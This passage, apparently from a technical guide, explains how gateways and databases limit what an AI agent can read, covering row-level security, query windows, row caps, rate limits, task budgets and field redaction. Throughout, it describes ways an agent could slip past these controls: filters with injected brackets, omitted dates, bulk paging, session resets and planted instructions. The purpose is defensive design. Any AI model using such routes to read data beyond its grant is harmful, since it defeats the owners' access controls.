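Later databases adopted the same approach. Byun (2004), in *Access Control by Query Modification*, a set of seminar slides, covers the 1974 paper alongside Oracle's Virtual Private Database, which runs a function to obtain the condition it adds to each query. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has offered row-level security since 2016. For the accounts agent, an administrator could write:

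```sql
ALTER TABLE transactions ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY reconciler_ledgers ON transactions
  FOR SELECT TO reconciler
  USING (ledger_id IN ('L1', 'L2'));
```

The database then applies the ledger condition whenever the `reconciler` account reads from this table. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database tests this condition before any conditions in the user's query, except for functions trusted not to leak information. If an untrusted function in the query ran first, it could copy values from hidden rows before the policy excluded them.

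By default, PostgreSQL turns row-level security off for new tables, so any account that may read a table can read all of it. After an administrator turns it on, ordinary accounts see no rows until someone adds a policy. Superusers, accounts with a special exemption and, normally, the table's owner still see everything. An agent that connects through the account that created the tables would therefore bypass the restriction.

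PostgreSQL also joins multiple policies with "or" by default. If a developer adds a second policy to limit the agent to unreconciled payments, the agent can still read everything in ledgers L1 and L2, and can now also read the unreconciled payments in every other ledger. To narrow access, the developer has to declare the second policy `RESTRICTIVE`, which makes PostgreSQL join it with "and".

### When an "or" escapes the restriction

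Row-level security keeps the access condition separate from the query, so the wording of the query cannot change how the two combine. A gateway that builds queries by joining pieces of text has no such protection. Take the agent's earlier request for transactions that are unreconciled or above €1,000. If the gateway adds the ledger rule without brackets, the rule applies only to the second half of the agent's filter, because SQL evaluates AND first:

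| Transaction | Correct result | Result without brackets |
|---|---|---|
| L1, unreconciled, €200 | Returned | Returned |
| L2, reconciled, €5,000 | Returned | Returned |
| Payroll, unreconciled, €900 | Withheld | Returned |
| Payroll, reconciled, €4,000 | Withheld | Withheld |

For March, the agent would receive all 490 unreconciled transactions, including the 260 from L3 and payroll. A developer who tested only with a transaction like the last one could miss the fault, because the faulty query correctly withholds that transaction.

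Putting brackets around the agent's text fixes this example, but it isn't a complete remedy if the agent can write any text it likes. Suppose the agent supplies this filter, with its own brackets in odd places:

```sql
amount > 1000) OR (status = 'unreconciled'
```

After the gateway adds the outer brackets and the ledger rule, the condition becomes:

```sql
(amount > 1000) OR (status = 'unreconciled')
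AND ledger_id IN ('L1', 'L2')
```

This returns every transaction above €1,000 from every ledger. A safer gateway parses the agent's filter into a structure, rejects it if it is malformed, and combines the whole filter with the ledger rule using "and". The gateway could also accept only separate arguments, such as a status and a minimum amount, and write the query itself. If it cannot guarantee that both the filter and the ledger rule will apply, it should refuse the call, as OBPE requires.

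### Passing the user's attributes to the data store

The accounts agent can read the same two ledgers whoever is using it, but many agents serve a whole staff, and the records they should read depend on who is asking. In August 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) published *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which describes a chat application that sales and finance employees share. When an employee logs in, the login service puts their department in a signed token, which the platform checks before any agent code runs.

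The design uses the token differently for each kind of data. For DynamoDB, AWS's database service, the agent exchanges the token for a temporary credential that lasts 15 minutes and is tagged with the department. AWS's permission system compares the tag with the partition key, which divides the table by department, and refuses requests for any other department's records. No finance data leaves the database if the agent asks for it on behalf of a salesperson. The agent cannot change the tag, which comes from the signed token, and the agent's own credential gives it no access to the table. This works only if the table uses the department as its partition key, so a company may have to reorganise existing data.

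Documents in Bedrock Knowledge Bases, AWS's document-search service, get weaker protection. Each document has a department label, and the agent's code adds a filter for the user's department to every search. AWS cautions that the application enforces this limit, because AWS's permission system cannot check the filter's contents. If a bug removed the filter, the search could return documents from every department. AWS recommends a separate knowledge base for each department where a company needs stricter isolation.

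AWS itself criticises agents that have broad credentials and rely on their own code to add conditions to database queries, because one bug or successful manipulation can expose the whole dataset. The document filter has much the same weakness. A gateway outside the agent could add the filter instead, provided the agent had no other way to reach the search service.

For Salesforce, an outside service that stores customer records, the platform exchanges the user's identity for a Salesforce token. Salesforce then applies its own sharing rules, so the agent's query needs no department condition.

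This design keeps an agent within its user's access. If that access is broader than the task requires, the company still needs a separate limit for the agent.

### How the wrong records still get through

An allowlist can name the right resources and still fail if the gateway misidentifies what the agent is asking for. Suppose the agent works for a company called Acme and sends these arguments:

```json
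{ "tenant": "acme", "ledger_id": "L9" }
```

L9 belongs to another customer of the same accounting service. A badly written server might compare `"acme"` with the credential, find a match, and fetch L9. The ownership lookup that Zhu and colleagues require would catch this. They also require this check to work together with any list of permitted resources. If ledger numbers are unique only within each company, another customer may also have a ledger called L1, and a list containing only "L1" would not distinguish the two ledgers.

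Problems can also arise when one resource has two names. In AC4A's credit-card example, an agent can request transactions by month or ask for the most recent ones. Suppose a user grants access to January's transactions and the agent asks for the last five. A conservative implementation denies the request, even if all five are from January, because it treats the two kinds of request as unrelated. A more precise one could check the dates and allow the request.

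A resource name that can change its target is a security risk. If the gateway approves a request for `current-ledger` while that name points to L1, and someone points it to payroll before the data is fetched, the store may return payroll records. The gateway should convert the name to a permanent identifier once, check that identifier, and use it to fetch the data.

Permissions and labels can also be out of date. PostgreSQL's documentation describes an administrator who lowers a user's access level and, in the same transaction, puts a new secret in a row the user could previously read. If the user is already waiting to read and lock that row, the database may check the old access level and return the new secret. That requires unlucky timing, but a search index can stay out of date for much longer. Wallace (2026) notes in *AI agent access control*, a guide from the database company Redis,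 that indexes may copy permission changes only periodically, so an agent can still find a document after losing access to it. A separate check against current permissions would catch this.

Overlapping permissions can also make a revocation incomplete. In AC4A, if a user grants access to October 2026 and later to the whole year, revoking the permission for the year leaves October readable.

Finally, a tool can return forbidden records along with a permitted one. For example, a tool that returns a transaction from L1 might include the matching payment from another ledger or an attached invoice. The gateway has to check each of these as a separate resource. PostgreSQL's policies apply to one table at a time, so the policy on `transactions` would not protect a table of invoices.

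Stonebraker and Wong's method restricts each use of a table in a query separately, which protects linked records but can remove too much. They describe a user who can see names, salaries and managers only for employees who earn more than their managers. Suppose Ana earns more than her manager, Ben, but Ben earns less than his. If the user asks which employees earn more than their managers, the database has to compare Ana's record with Ben's. The user may not see Ben's record, so the database cannot use it and leaves Ana out of the answer. A request for all names and salaries would have included her. An agent that writes its own queries could therefore get different answers to the same question, depending on how it wrote the query.

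Search can also connect records that nobody deliberately linked. Wallace imagines a support agent searching for everything about a billing dispute on account 4471. The search returns three passages from an internal finance document that mentions the account in a footnote. Permission to read about the account does not determine whether the agent may read that document, so the document needs its own access label.

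## Limiting the period and number of rows in a query

An agent that can read only ledgers L1 and L2 could still copy ten years of payments from them, even if its task concerns a single month. The accounts policy therefore limits each call to 31 days and 100 rows, but an agent could still retrieve more by making many calls.

### The rule for the length of a query window

OpenPort limits the query window because a long one exposes more data and costs more to run. Zhu and colleagues write the rule like this:

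```
Δ(s, e) = (e − s) / day ≤ d_max
```

Here *s* is the start of the period, *e* is the end, and *d_max* is the largest number of days the policy allows. The gateway fills in any missing date before subtracting, and it must refuse the call if the result is too large.

Suppose the accounts agent asks for transactions from 1 January to 1 April 2026. January has 31 days, February 28 and March 31, so the difference is 90 days and the gateway refuses. Other requests give these results:

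| Start | End | Difference | Under a 31-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1 April | 90 days | Refused |
| 1 March | 31 March | 30 days | Allowed |
| 1 March | 1 April | 31 days | Allowed |
| 1 March | 2 April | 32 days | Refused |
| 1 April | 1 January | −90 days | Allowed by the formula |

The reversed dates satisfy the formula because −90 is less than 31. Most backends would return nothing, but one that swaps reversed dates would return the whole quarter. The gateway should also refuse any request whose start date is after its end date.

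### Missing dates, last days and time zones

Many tools let the caller leave dates out. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a guide to writing rules for its agent platform AgentCore, includes a sample tool that fetches an account's history and has optional start and end dates. If a gateway checked the window only when both dates were present, an agent could avoid the limit by omitting one.

Filling in missing dates first closes that gap, but the choice of default matters. Suppose the agent gives only an end date, 1 April. If the gateway sets the start to the date of the company's first transaction, it will refuse the call. If it sets the start to 31 days before the end, the agent gets the data for March. Wirelog, an event-analytics service, defaults to the last 7 days for event queries and the last 30 for user queries. Short defaults are convenient, but an agent that needs the full history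 may not notice that it received only part of it.

The gateway must also send the backend the dates it filled in. If it checks its own default dates but forwards the original request, the backend may apply a different default, such as returning rows from all dates.

Backends differ on whether a period includes its last day. Wirelog includes the start date and excludes the end date, so 1 March to 1 April covers the 31 days of March. A backend that includes the end date would return 32 days for the same request, one more than the policy intends. For the reconciler's original call, for 1 to 31 March, a backend that excludes the end date would omit 31 March, when a company may well pay many of its suppliers.

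Time zones cause similar errors at the start and end of a period. A payment made in Berlin at 00:30 on 1 April 2026 belongs to April, but in UTC it is still 22:30 on 31 March. The gateway and the backend therefore need to use the same time zone. The simplest way to ensure this is for the gateway to convert the start and end dates to exact times, check those, and send them to the backend.

Clock changes can make a month exceed a 31-day limit if the gateway counts hours. October 2026 lasts 745 hours in Berlin, one more than 31 times 24, so the gateway would refuse a request for the whole month. *New issue caused by tweaking limits_config max_query_length*, a post on the Grafana Labs forum, describes what was probably a similar problem in Loki, the company's log-storage system. Loki rejected a dashboard's query because it covered 742 hours and 59 minutes, and the limit was 30 days and one hour.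 A 31-day month with a spring clock change lasts 743 hours, so the query probably covered all of March. The user raised the limit to just over a year, and the dashboard began to time out instead.

The policy must also specify which date the query window applies to. A ledger might store the day of a payment, the day someone recorded it and the day someone last edited it. Suppose that in March a clerk corrects a supplier's name on ten years of records. If the window applies to the last edit, a single 31-day query could return all ten years. For reconciliation, the payment date makes more sense. If the tool also accepts a filter such as `updated_since`, the gateway must still apply the limit to the payment date.

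### A short window can still reach any date

Limiting the period each query can cover stops a careless agent from reading the company's entire history in one call, and it forces anyone who wants that history to leave many entries in the audit log. It doesn't limit how much an agent can read in total. Under a 31-day limit, an agent can read a year of data in 12 calls and ten years in 118.

For that, the policy needs a limit on reach, meaning the earliest and latest dates that any query may touch. If the reconciler is working on the first quarter of 2026, the company could require all of the following:

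```
s ≥ 2026-01-01
e ≤ 2026-04-01
0 ≤ (e − s) / day ≤ 31
```

Now the agent can make as many calls as it likes without reading a transaction from 2025.

*The AnyLog Edge Data Fabric* (Shadmon, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps industrial data on computers at the factories, vehicles and other sites that produce it. AnyLog's access policies list which identities may use which services, databases, tables and time ranges. The software that holds the data enforces these policies and refuses any request that no policy permits. A company could use this to let a maintenance agent read one machine's sensor table for the week before a breakdown and nothing earlier.

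The permitted range can be fixed, like the quarter above, or move, like "the last 90 days". A moving range suits a job that runs every month, because nobody has to update it. But an agent that runs all year and saves its results will eventually have read the whole year's data. A fixed range prevents this but may exclude data the task needs. If a customer pays a March invoice on 8 April, an agent confined to the first quarter will report the invoice as unpaid.

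In Splunk, a platform for searching logs, a user with several roles gets the least restrictive of their limits on how far back a search may go. Adding a strict role to an account that already has a loose one therefore does not tighten the limit, which can surprise administrators. OBPE does the opposite for row caps and applies the lowest one.

### Row caps and paging

A row cap controls how many records a query returns, which a query window doesn't do because a month might hold 20 transactions in a quiet ledger and 20,000 in a busy one.

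Millstone and colleagues have the gateway check the cap again on the response, because a backend may not enforce it as intended. If the gateway sends `limit=100` to a service that expects `page_size`, the service may ignore the parameter and return its usual 500 records. Or the service may apply the limit to invoices when the policy's author meant invoice lines, and each invoice has dozens of lines. The second check keeps the extra rows from the model, but only after the backend has done the work and sent them to the gateway, so it is still worthwhile to send the right limit in the first place.

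Capping the number of rows a query returns does not limit how much information those rows contain. A query for the total of all payments returns one row, however many transactions it adds up, and an agent can sometimes work out hidden values from such figures.

An agent can also get around a per-call cap by paging, which it needs to do its job. The reconciler, for example, may read 230 unreconciled transactions for March. With a cap of 100 rows per call, it reads all 230 in three calls, which return 100, 100 and 30 rows.

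Removing the marker that lets an agent request the next page would mostly inconvenience agents doing legitimate work. An agent trying to read everything could query 1 to 5 March, then 6 to 10 March, and so on, without ever needing a second page.

Each page should go through the same checks as a new call. If the finance department removes L2 from the policy after the agent has read page one, page two should contain no L2 transactions, even if the page marker came from a query that included them.

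Paging can also miss records. Suppose the reconciler marks each page of payments as reconciled before it asks for the next. After page one, 130 unreconciled payments remain. If the agent then asks the backend to skip the first 100 results, it gets the last 30 and misses the other 100. Using a marker that identifies the last transaction returned, instead of a position in the list, avoids this as long as the order of the list stays the same.

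### How fast an agent can read

OpenPort also limits how often an agent can call. Its specification gives this rule for admitting a request at time *t*:

```
N_k,u(t) < L
```

*N* is the number of requests the gateway has accepted from key *k* at network address *u* during the preceding *W* seconds, and *L* is the maximum. The reference implementation sets *L* to 240 and *W* to 60. With 100 rows per call, an agent could read 24,000 rows a minute, or 1.44 million an hour.

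Suppose L1 and L2 together hold 50,000 transactions from ten years, and the policy does not limit reach. To copy them all, the agent would need 118 query windows and at most 618 calls, allowing for a nearly empty last page in each window. At 240 calls a minute, that takes less than three minutes. An agent could therefore obey the 31-day limit, the row cap and the rate limit on every call and still copy everything before anyone had read the first alert.

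The reference rate is better suited to protecting the server from a runaway loop. Reconciling March takes three calls, so a company that wants to protect the data could allow 20 calls an hour, lowering the maximum to 2,000 rows an hour.

Zhu and colleagues call their rule "fixed-window", but the formula counts requests over the 60 seconds before each call. A fixed-window counter resets at set times, such as the start of each minute. With such a counter, an agent could make 240 calls just before a reset and another 240 just after it, and receive 48,000 rows within seconds. The formula would block the second burst, so developers should implement the formula rather than a fixed-window counter.

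Because the count applies to each combination of key and address, an agent that runs from four addresses gets four allowances, or 96,000 rows a minute. Its allowance may also double while an administrator replaces its key, since OpenPort suggests keeping the old key valid for a while alongside the new one. Zhu and colleagues recommend, but don't require, a further limit for each registered application that covers all of its keys. A company that relies on the rate limit to protect data should treat this further limit as required.

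AgentCore lets administrators set rate limits for a caller, a tool or a service behind the gateway, and a call has to satisfy all of them. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, the gateway lets calls through by default if the rate-limiting service is down. AWS warns customers not to rely on these limits alone as a security boundary. This default is reasonable for smoothing out traffic, since a fault in the limiter shouldn't take the service offline. Refusing calls would be safer if the aim is to stop someone from copying a ledger.

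### Refusing a large query or shortening it

When an agent asks for 90 days and the policy allows 31, the gateway can refuse the call or return a shorter period. OpenPort refuses, as does Loki when an administrator attaches limits to an access policy. According to Grafana Labs, Loki checks the query's whole period before running it and, if the period is too long, returns an error with instructions for adjusting the query. The error in the forum post included both the length requested and the limit, which is enough for an agent to divide the period into smaller parts. Loki doesn't enforce these limits for managed alerts, so an operator should be cautious about letting an agent create alert rules.

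Splunk's `srchTimeWin` setting limits the time range of a search, counting back from the search's latest time. With a limit of 31 days, a search from 1 January to 1 April would cover only 1 March to 1 April. Loki rejects a query if its time range is too long, but trims the range if it reaches too far back.

Silently shortening a query's period is dangerous because the agent may mistake a partial result for a complete one. Suppose a supplier, Harbour Print, claims that the company never paid its January invoice. The agent searches from 1 January to 1 April, but the gateway returns only records from March. The company paid on 20 January, so the agent finds no payment and reports that the supplier is right. The company might then pay twice. If the gateway had refused the search, the agent could have made three calls, one for each month, and found the payment.

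A warning that rows are missing can reveal hidden data, but a warning about dates hardly does. The agent already knows which period it requested, and the gateway can name the period it used without disclosing anything about the records. If a gateway does shorten queries, its response could include something like this:

```json
{
  "requested_period": ["2026-01-01", "2026-04-01"],
  "returned_period": ["2026-03-01", "2026-04-01"],
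  "complete": false
}
```

A model can overlook a note like that, so refusing the query is the better default for dates. A refused query returns no records from which the model could draw conclusions.

The gateway can't tell whether a query exceeds the row cap until the query has run. Refusing it at that point would waste the work and leave the agent to guess at a narrower query. It is more practical to return the first 100 rows and state that there are more. The gateway should remove forbidden rows before checking whether there are more. Otherwise, an agent that received 80 permitted rows out of 490 matches could learn from the notice that hidden rows exist.

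A refusal is also more useful if it includes the limit. OpenPort uses the same reason code for a forbidden ledger and an overlong query window, but its error format has room for a message and further details, where the gateway could state the 31-day maximum. It would be even better if the agent knew the limit before calling the tool. Redpanda's production version of OBPE puts argument limits in each tool's input schema, the formal description of what the tool accepts. A schema can set a maximum of 100 on `limit`, but JSON Schema, the usual schema language, can't subtract one date from another, so the 31-day rule would have to go in the tool's written description.

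A query can also return partial results when the data is stored at many sites. In AnyLog, a coordinator sends a query to the sites that hold the data and combines their answers, and local policies help determine which sites take part. If two out of ten factories don't permit the requested dates, a company-wide average could cover only the other eight, so the agent would need to know which sites contributed.

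### Limiting the total across many calls

The gateway has to track earlier calls to limit how much an agent reads over a whole task. The reconciler needs three pages to cover March, so the company might give it a budget of 400 rows, enough for those pages and one repeat. An agent could not copy ten years of transactions within that budget, however it divided its queries.

If the budget runs out early, the agent will have reconciled only part of the month, and the response should include a code that explains why. OpenPort lets developers add their own codes, so they could create one for this case. The existing `agent.rate_limited` code would be wrong because it means the program should wait and try again, and a budget for one task never refills.

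Rules of this kind became easier to write in August 2026, when AWS released Dogwood, a policy language that extends Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so the same request always gets the same answer, while a Dogwood rule can also depend on what the agent did earlier. A rule can check whether something happened within a given time, count how often it happened or how many different values were involved, or add up a total. A company could use the count of different values to stop a support agent from opening more than, say, ten customers' accounts in an hour.

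AgentCore already supports these rules, which AWS calls temporal policies. One of its examples blocks a fourth transfer within five minutes. For the reconciler, a similar rule might look like this in simplified form:

```
forbid list_transactions
when number of list_transactions requests
     in this session, in the last 24 hours > 4
```

The count includes the current request, so the gateway would refuse the fifth call. The agent could read at most 400 rows, at 100 rows per call.

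Another AWS example blocks transfers once their amounts, which the caller supplies as an argument, add up to 3,000. The nearest equivalent for reads is the `limit` argument, which only roughly measures the number of rows returned. A request with a limit of 100 would use 100 rows of the agent's budget even if it returned a last page of 30, and a request with a limit of 500 would use 500 even if the gateway cut it to 100.

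Counting the rows returned would be more accurate, but it fails when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ gives the example of three simultaneous $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers refuses the third. Similarly, an agent with 150 rows left could send three reads at once and receive 300 rows.

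A gateway can solve this by reserving 100 rows when a call starts and releasing any that the call doesn't use. AgentCore does something similar when it limits tokens, the units of text that language models process. According to AWS, the gateway estimates the input size before the call and records the actual total afterwards, so usage can temporarily exceed the limit. A row budget can avoid this because the row cap sets a maximum that the gateway can reserve in advance.

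AgentCore's temporal policies have weaknesses that matter more for security. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the gateway keeps a separate history for each session and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. Starting a new session therefore resets every count, and AWS says such a limit won't stop a determined caller. The program around the model should set the identifier, for the same reason it should set the agent's identity. Even then, an agent that starts a new session for each task gets its full allowance again each time.

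The rules can also cover no more than the past 24 hours, so they can't enforce a monthly quota. An agent limited to 400 rows a day could still collect 12,000 in a 30-day month. When an administrator adds or changes a temporal policy, AgentCore ends the open sessions, and new ones begin with an empty history. Lowering the row limit mid-task would therefore reset the agent's count to zero. A company that needs a longer or firmer limit has to keep its own count, tied to the identity that the platform attaches to each call.

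Spending limits are a poor substitute for limits on a query's period and number of rows. In December 2026, AWS announced Bedrock Gateway, which lets administrators cap what each user or group spends on AI models (ETV Bharat, *AWS re:Invent 20926*, 2026). An agent could read a few hundred payroll records without coming near such a cap, because they cost very little to process.

Enforcing a budget depends on a reliable history of events. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's developers expect an operator to provide, among other things, trustworthy timestamps, proof that each event is genuine, storage that survives a failure, and strict separation between tenants. Millstone and colleagues add that the gateway must put events in one agreed order and decide competing requests one at a time. If two gateway servers keep separate counts, an agent that reaches both gets twice its budget. OpenPort's reference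 implementation keeps its counts in memory, so a restart would erase them. Zhu and colleagues advise using shared, persistent storage in production instead.

With history-based rules, Dogwood may take longer to reach a decision as the record of events grows, and the tools that check Cedar policies for mistakes can't analyse the rules' temporal conditions. The record is also sensitive because it shows which accounts an agent looked up and when. A simple row budget needs only a running total for each agent, so a company can delete the detailed entries on whatever schedule its auditors allow and still enforce the limit.

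## How fields are removed or masked

Limits on ledgers, dates and rows control which records the accounts agent receives, but each record still contains the supplier's tax number and the memo. The agent's policy lists both as fields to redact, so the gateway has to remove or mask them before it returns the answer. It can delete a field, blank it, show part of it, replace it with a stand-in, or search its text for sensitive strings.

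### Redaction as a function

Zhu and colleagues describe redaction as a function that takes a record and a policy and returns two results:

```
Present(o, p) → (o′, F)
```

Here *o* is the original record, *p* is the policy, *o′* is the redacted record, and *F* is the set of field paths the gateway redacted. The gateway can write *F* to the audit log and may also send it to the agent.

For a policy that deletes fields, a short recursive function is enough:

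```
present(record, hide):
    output = full copy of record
    F = empty set
    walk(output, "", hide, F)
    return output, F

walk(node, path, hide, F):
    if node is a list:
        for each item in node:
            walk(item, path, hide, F)
    else if node is an object:
        for each key in a copy of node's keys:
            field = join(path, key)
            if field is in hide:
                delete node[key]
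                add field to F
            else:
                walk(node[key], field, hide, F)
```

`join` puts a dot between its two parts, or returns just the key at the top level. The redaction function works on a copy to keep the stored record intact for other callers, who may be allowed to see it in full.

Suppose the gateway runs it on the sample transaction, with `hide` containing `counterparty.tax_id` and `memo`:

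```json
{
  "id": "tx_1042",
  "ledger_id": "L1",
  "date": "2026-03-14",
  "amount": "1840.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "status": "unreconciled",
  "counterparty": {
    "name": "Harbour Print Ltd",
    "tax_id": "EX-4821-7730"
  },
  "memo": "Inv 7731, late fee waived, call Dana on 555-0142"
}
```

The first six fields hold plain values and aren't in `hide`, so the function leaves them alone. `counterparty` holds an object, so the function goes inside, keeps `counterparty.name` and deletes `counterparty.tax_id`. Finally, it deletes `memo`. The agent receives this:

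```json
{
  "id": "tx_1042",
  "ledger_id": "L1",
  "date": "2026-03-14",
  "amount": "1840.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "status": "unreconciled",
  "counterparty": {
    "name": "Harbour Print Ltd"
  }
}
```

*F* is `{"counterparty.tax_id", "memo"}`.

Deleting the field is only one option. The table shows what the agent could receive instead:

| Operation | Original | What the agent receives | What the operation guarantees |
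|---|---|---|---|
| Strip | `EX-4821-7730` | No `tax_id` field | The value is absent from this field |
| Full mask | `EX-4821-7730` | `null` or `[REDACTED]` | The value is absent from this field |
| Partial mask | `EX-4821-7730` | `********7730` | The hidden characters are absent from this field |
| Token | `EX-4821-7730` | `TAX_1` | The value is absent, but someone with the lookup table can restore it |
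| Pattern mask | `call Dana on 555-0142` | `call Dana on [PHONE]`, if the pattern matches | Nothing beyond the strings it recognises |

### Deleting or blanking a field

Stripping a field or masking it fully gives the strongest guarantee, but that guarantee covers only one field in one response. Millstone and colleagues claim only this for OBPE, because a hidden tax number may also appear elsewhere, and an agent can sometimes infer a hidden value from other data.

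Neither operation interferes with a task that doesn't need the value. The accounts agent doesn't need tax numbers for reconciliation, which uses amounts, dates and names. But an agent looking for suppliers with no tax number on file would wrongly include Harbour Print, because a deleted field or a `null` looks the same as missing data.

A marker such as `[REDACTED]` prevents that misunderstanding but can cause other problems. A program that expects a number in the field may reject the text. An agent might also read a supplier's record, correct the address and save the whole record, overwriting the real tax number with the marker. Kindo's *MCP API data loss prevention*, the documentation for a gateway that redacts tool results, warns developers not to write placeholders back.

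Stripping a field can also break a program if the tool's output schema requires it. Redpanda's production version of OBPE avoids this by changing the schema to match, including the advertised type of masked fields.

### Showing part of a value

An agent can use the last four characters of a tax number to check whether a supplier's letter probably quotes the right one. The response omits the hidden characters, although a mask with one asterisk per character reveals the length. Short values need special treatment because a mask that keeps four characters would reveal an entire four-digit code.

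Masks that show different parts of a value can reveal more together than either does alone. If one tool returns `EX-4********` and another returns `********7730`, an agent that calls both is missing only `821-`. If it knows where the hyphen goes, 1,000 possibilities remain. The company should choose one mask for each kind of value and use it in every tool.

### Replacing a value with a token

A token lets an agent refer to a value without seeing it. The gateway could replace the tax number with `TAX_1` and keep a private table linking the two. If the agent later passed `TAX_1` to a supplier search, the gateway could put the real number back into the query. Snowflake's *Understanding Column-level Security* describes a related method for data warehouses, in which a company replaces values with tokens before loading the data and restores the original values when someone runs a query.

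Numbered tokens also help a model tell people apart. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) replaced names in synthetic résumés with markers such as `[PERSON_1]`. The model could still tell that an applicant and their reference were different people, which a single `[REDACTED]` marker would have hidden. But "Andre Kowalczyk" became `[PERSON_1]` and "Andre" became `[PERSON_2]`, so a model could mistake one applicant for two people.

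How much the form of a token matters depends on the task. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, tested four models on 200 tasks involving material such as file paths and credentials. With the original text, the models completed 93.5% to 100% of the tasks. Generic labels cut this to 2.5% for every model, and labels that gave the type of value raised it only to between 20.5% and 38.5%. SlotGuard's replacements, which kept useful structure, brought it back to between 89.5% and 100%. For example, SlotGuard changes the first path below to the second:

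```
/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf
[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf
```

An agent can still recognise a PDF in a legal folder and ask a program to open it. Anyone who reads the agent's transcript can also see that the file is there, which may itself be sensitive. The tasks also relied heavily on the hidden values, so the results are weak evidence about a job like reconciliation, which doesn't need the tax number.

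The lookup table needs as much protection as the values it contains. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), which describes a similar system, notes that someone who reads part of the table recovers the values in that part, and that a stolen credential can allow unauthorised restoration. The gateway must also restrict where it restores tokens. If it restored them in outgoing email, an attacker could obtain the real value by telling the agent to send `TAX_1` to an outside address. SlotGuard restores values only in the trusted software that runs the tools, and only after checking that the token exists, has the expected type and is within its permitted scope.

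A hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the value, can serve as a token without a lookup table. Equal values get equal hashes, which lets an agent match records but also reveals which records share a value.

### Masking patterns in free text

Stripping the memo removes the useful invoice number along with Dana's telephone number. Ideally, the gateway would return "Inv 7731, late fee waived, call [PERSON] on [PHONE]". To do that, it has to find the sensitive parts of free text, which can contain anything.

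The simplest tool is a regular expression, a formula that describes the shape of a string. observability-mcp's *Log redaction* describes a server that masks 11 kinds of data in logs with regular expressions before an agent sees them, including email addresses, access keys and payment card numbers. None of the 11 covers names or telephone numbers, so Dana's details would get through. The regular expressions that Yashwant and colleagues used would also miss them, because the telephone pattern requires ten digits and Dana's number has seven.

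Regular expressions can also hide too much. observability-mcp may mistake a version number such as `1.2.3.4` for an IP address. It checks possible payment card numbers with a standard checksum so that it doesn't mask most order numbers and timestamps.

Names follow no fixed pattern, so finding them usually requires a language-processing model. In Yashwant and colleagues' test on 100 résumés, regular expressions plus a search for the applicant's known name caught 800 of 900 personal details but missed the names of all 100 references. Three designs that added a model caught all 900 details. The fastest took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, which is negligible compared with the nine seconds a typical language-model call takes.

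That perfect score probably had more to do with the résumés than with the detectors. The résumés shared one layout and drew on five reference names, and the developers had added a list of exceptions after the model mistook "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person. Two of the three successful designs used Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested Presidio on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, covering 51 types of personal information. Presidio found 23% of the details written out in full and 2% of partial ones, such as initials or the last digits of a number. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the five detectors tested, found 84% of the partial ones, but its overall score was only 0.636, where 1 means finding everything without false alarms.

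Accuracy also varies by type of personal information. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that Presidio found every email address in medical and legal text but only 52% to 62% of locations.

A redaction system can pass its own checks and still leak data. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a support assistant at a government agency that used regular expressions and a list of 417 usernames to make 64,701 replacements in old tickets. A check for the same patterns found no remaining matches. In a live test, however, the assistant repeated a technician's full name, which appeared in ordinary prose, because the list contained only usernames.

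Masking unexpectedly improved the assistant's answers, because the assistant stopped copying details from old cases into new replies.

When several masks run on the same text, OBPE requires that one mask's replacement text not match any later mask. For example, the marker "[removed, ask help@example.com]" would trigger a later email mask.

Pattern masking is most useful when an agent needs the text and some leakage is tolerable. It won't catch a planted instruction to fetch the payroll ledger, because the instruction needn't contain any personal data. For the accounts agent, removing the memo is safer. If the agent needs the invoice number, the accounting system could extract it into a separate field and return only that.

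### Listing what to hide or what to show

The function above uses a hide-list, which names the fields to remove and lets everything else through. A show-list names the fields to keep and removes everything else. Both can produce the same seven-field record today, but they behave differently when a developer changes the accounting system:

| Change | With a hide-list | With a show-list |
|---|---|---|
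| Adds `counterparty.iban`, a bank account number | The agent receives it | The gateway removes it |
| Adds `invoice_id` | The agent receives it | The gateway removes it until someone updates the list |
| Renames `tax_id` to `vat_number` | The agent receives the tax number | The gateway removes it |
| Renames `status` to `state` | The agent receives it under the new name | The agent loses a field it needs |

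Show-lists interrupt agents more often than hide-lists do, but somebody usually notices when an agent stops working. An outdated hide-list can expose tax numbers for months without causing an error. Show-lists are therefore the better default for sensitive records, and OBPE uses them to decide which fields to return.

To use a show-list, the function must test only fields that hold plain values. Otherwise it would delete `counterparty`, which is not on the list, before it reached `counterparty.name`.

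sqry's *MCP Response Redaction* describes a library that takes the show-list approach. sqry gives AI assistants information about a codebase, and the library removes confidential material before a cloud-hosted model sees it. Apart from a setting that turns redaction off, every preset redacts any field that isn't on its list, including fields from tools that developers add later. The standard preset keeps function names and documentation but replaces code with a note such as `[REDACTED: 3 lines of code]`. The strict preset also removes documentation and replaces filenames with hashes.

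sqry's lists mostly contain short names, such as `name` and `line`. That makes sense when `name` refers to a function, but a new tool might use the same key for a person, whose name would then presumably get through. Full paths such as `counterparty.name` are safer. According to the documentation, the library is complete and tested, but the sqry server doesn't yet use it by default.

### Filter rows before removing fields

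In the earlier example, the finance department wanted to withhold payments to private individuals, whom only the tax number distinguishes from companies. Suppose individuals' numbers begin with `P-` and companies' with `EX-`. If the gateway strips the tax number first, the result depends on how someone wrote the rule:

- "Remove payments whose tax number begins with `P-`" finds nothing to remove, so the agent receives every payment to an individual.
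- "Keep only payments whose tax number begins with `EX-`" finds nothing to keep, so the agent receives no payments at all.

The filter therefore needs the complete record, so a gateway that filters rows itself must fetch the tax number even though the agent will never receive it. If the data store can apply the row rule, the tax number can stay in the store.

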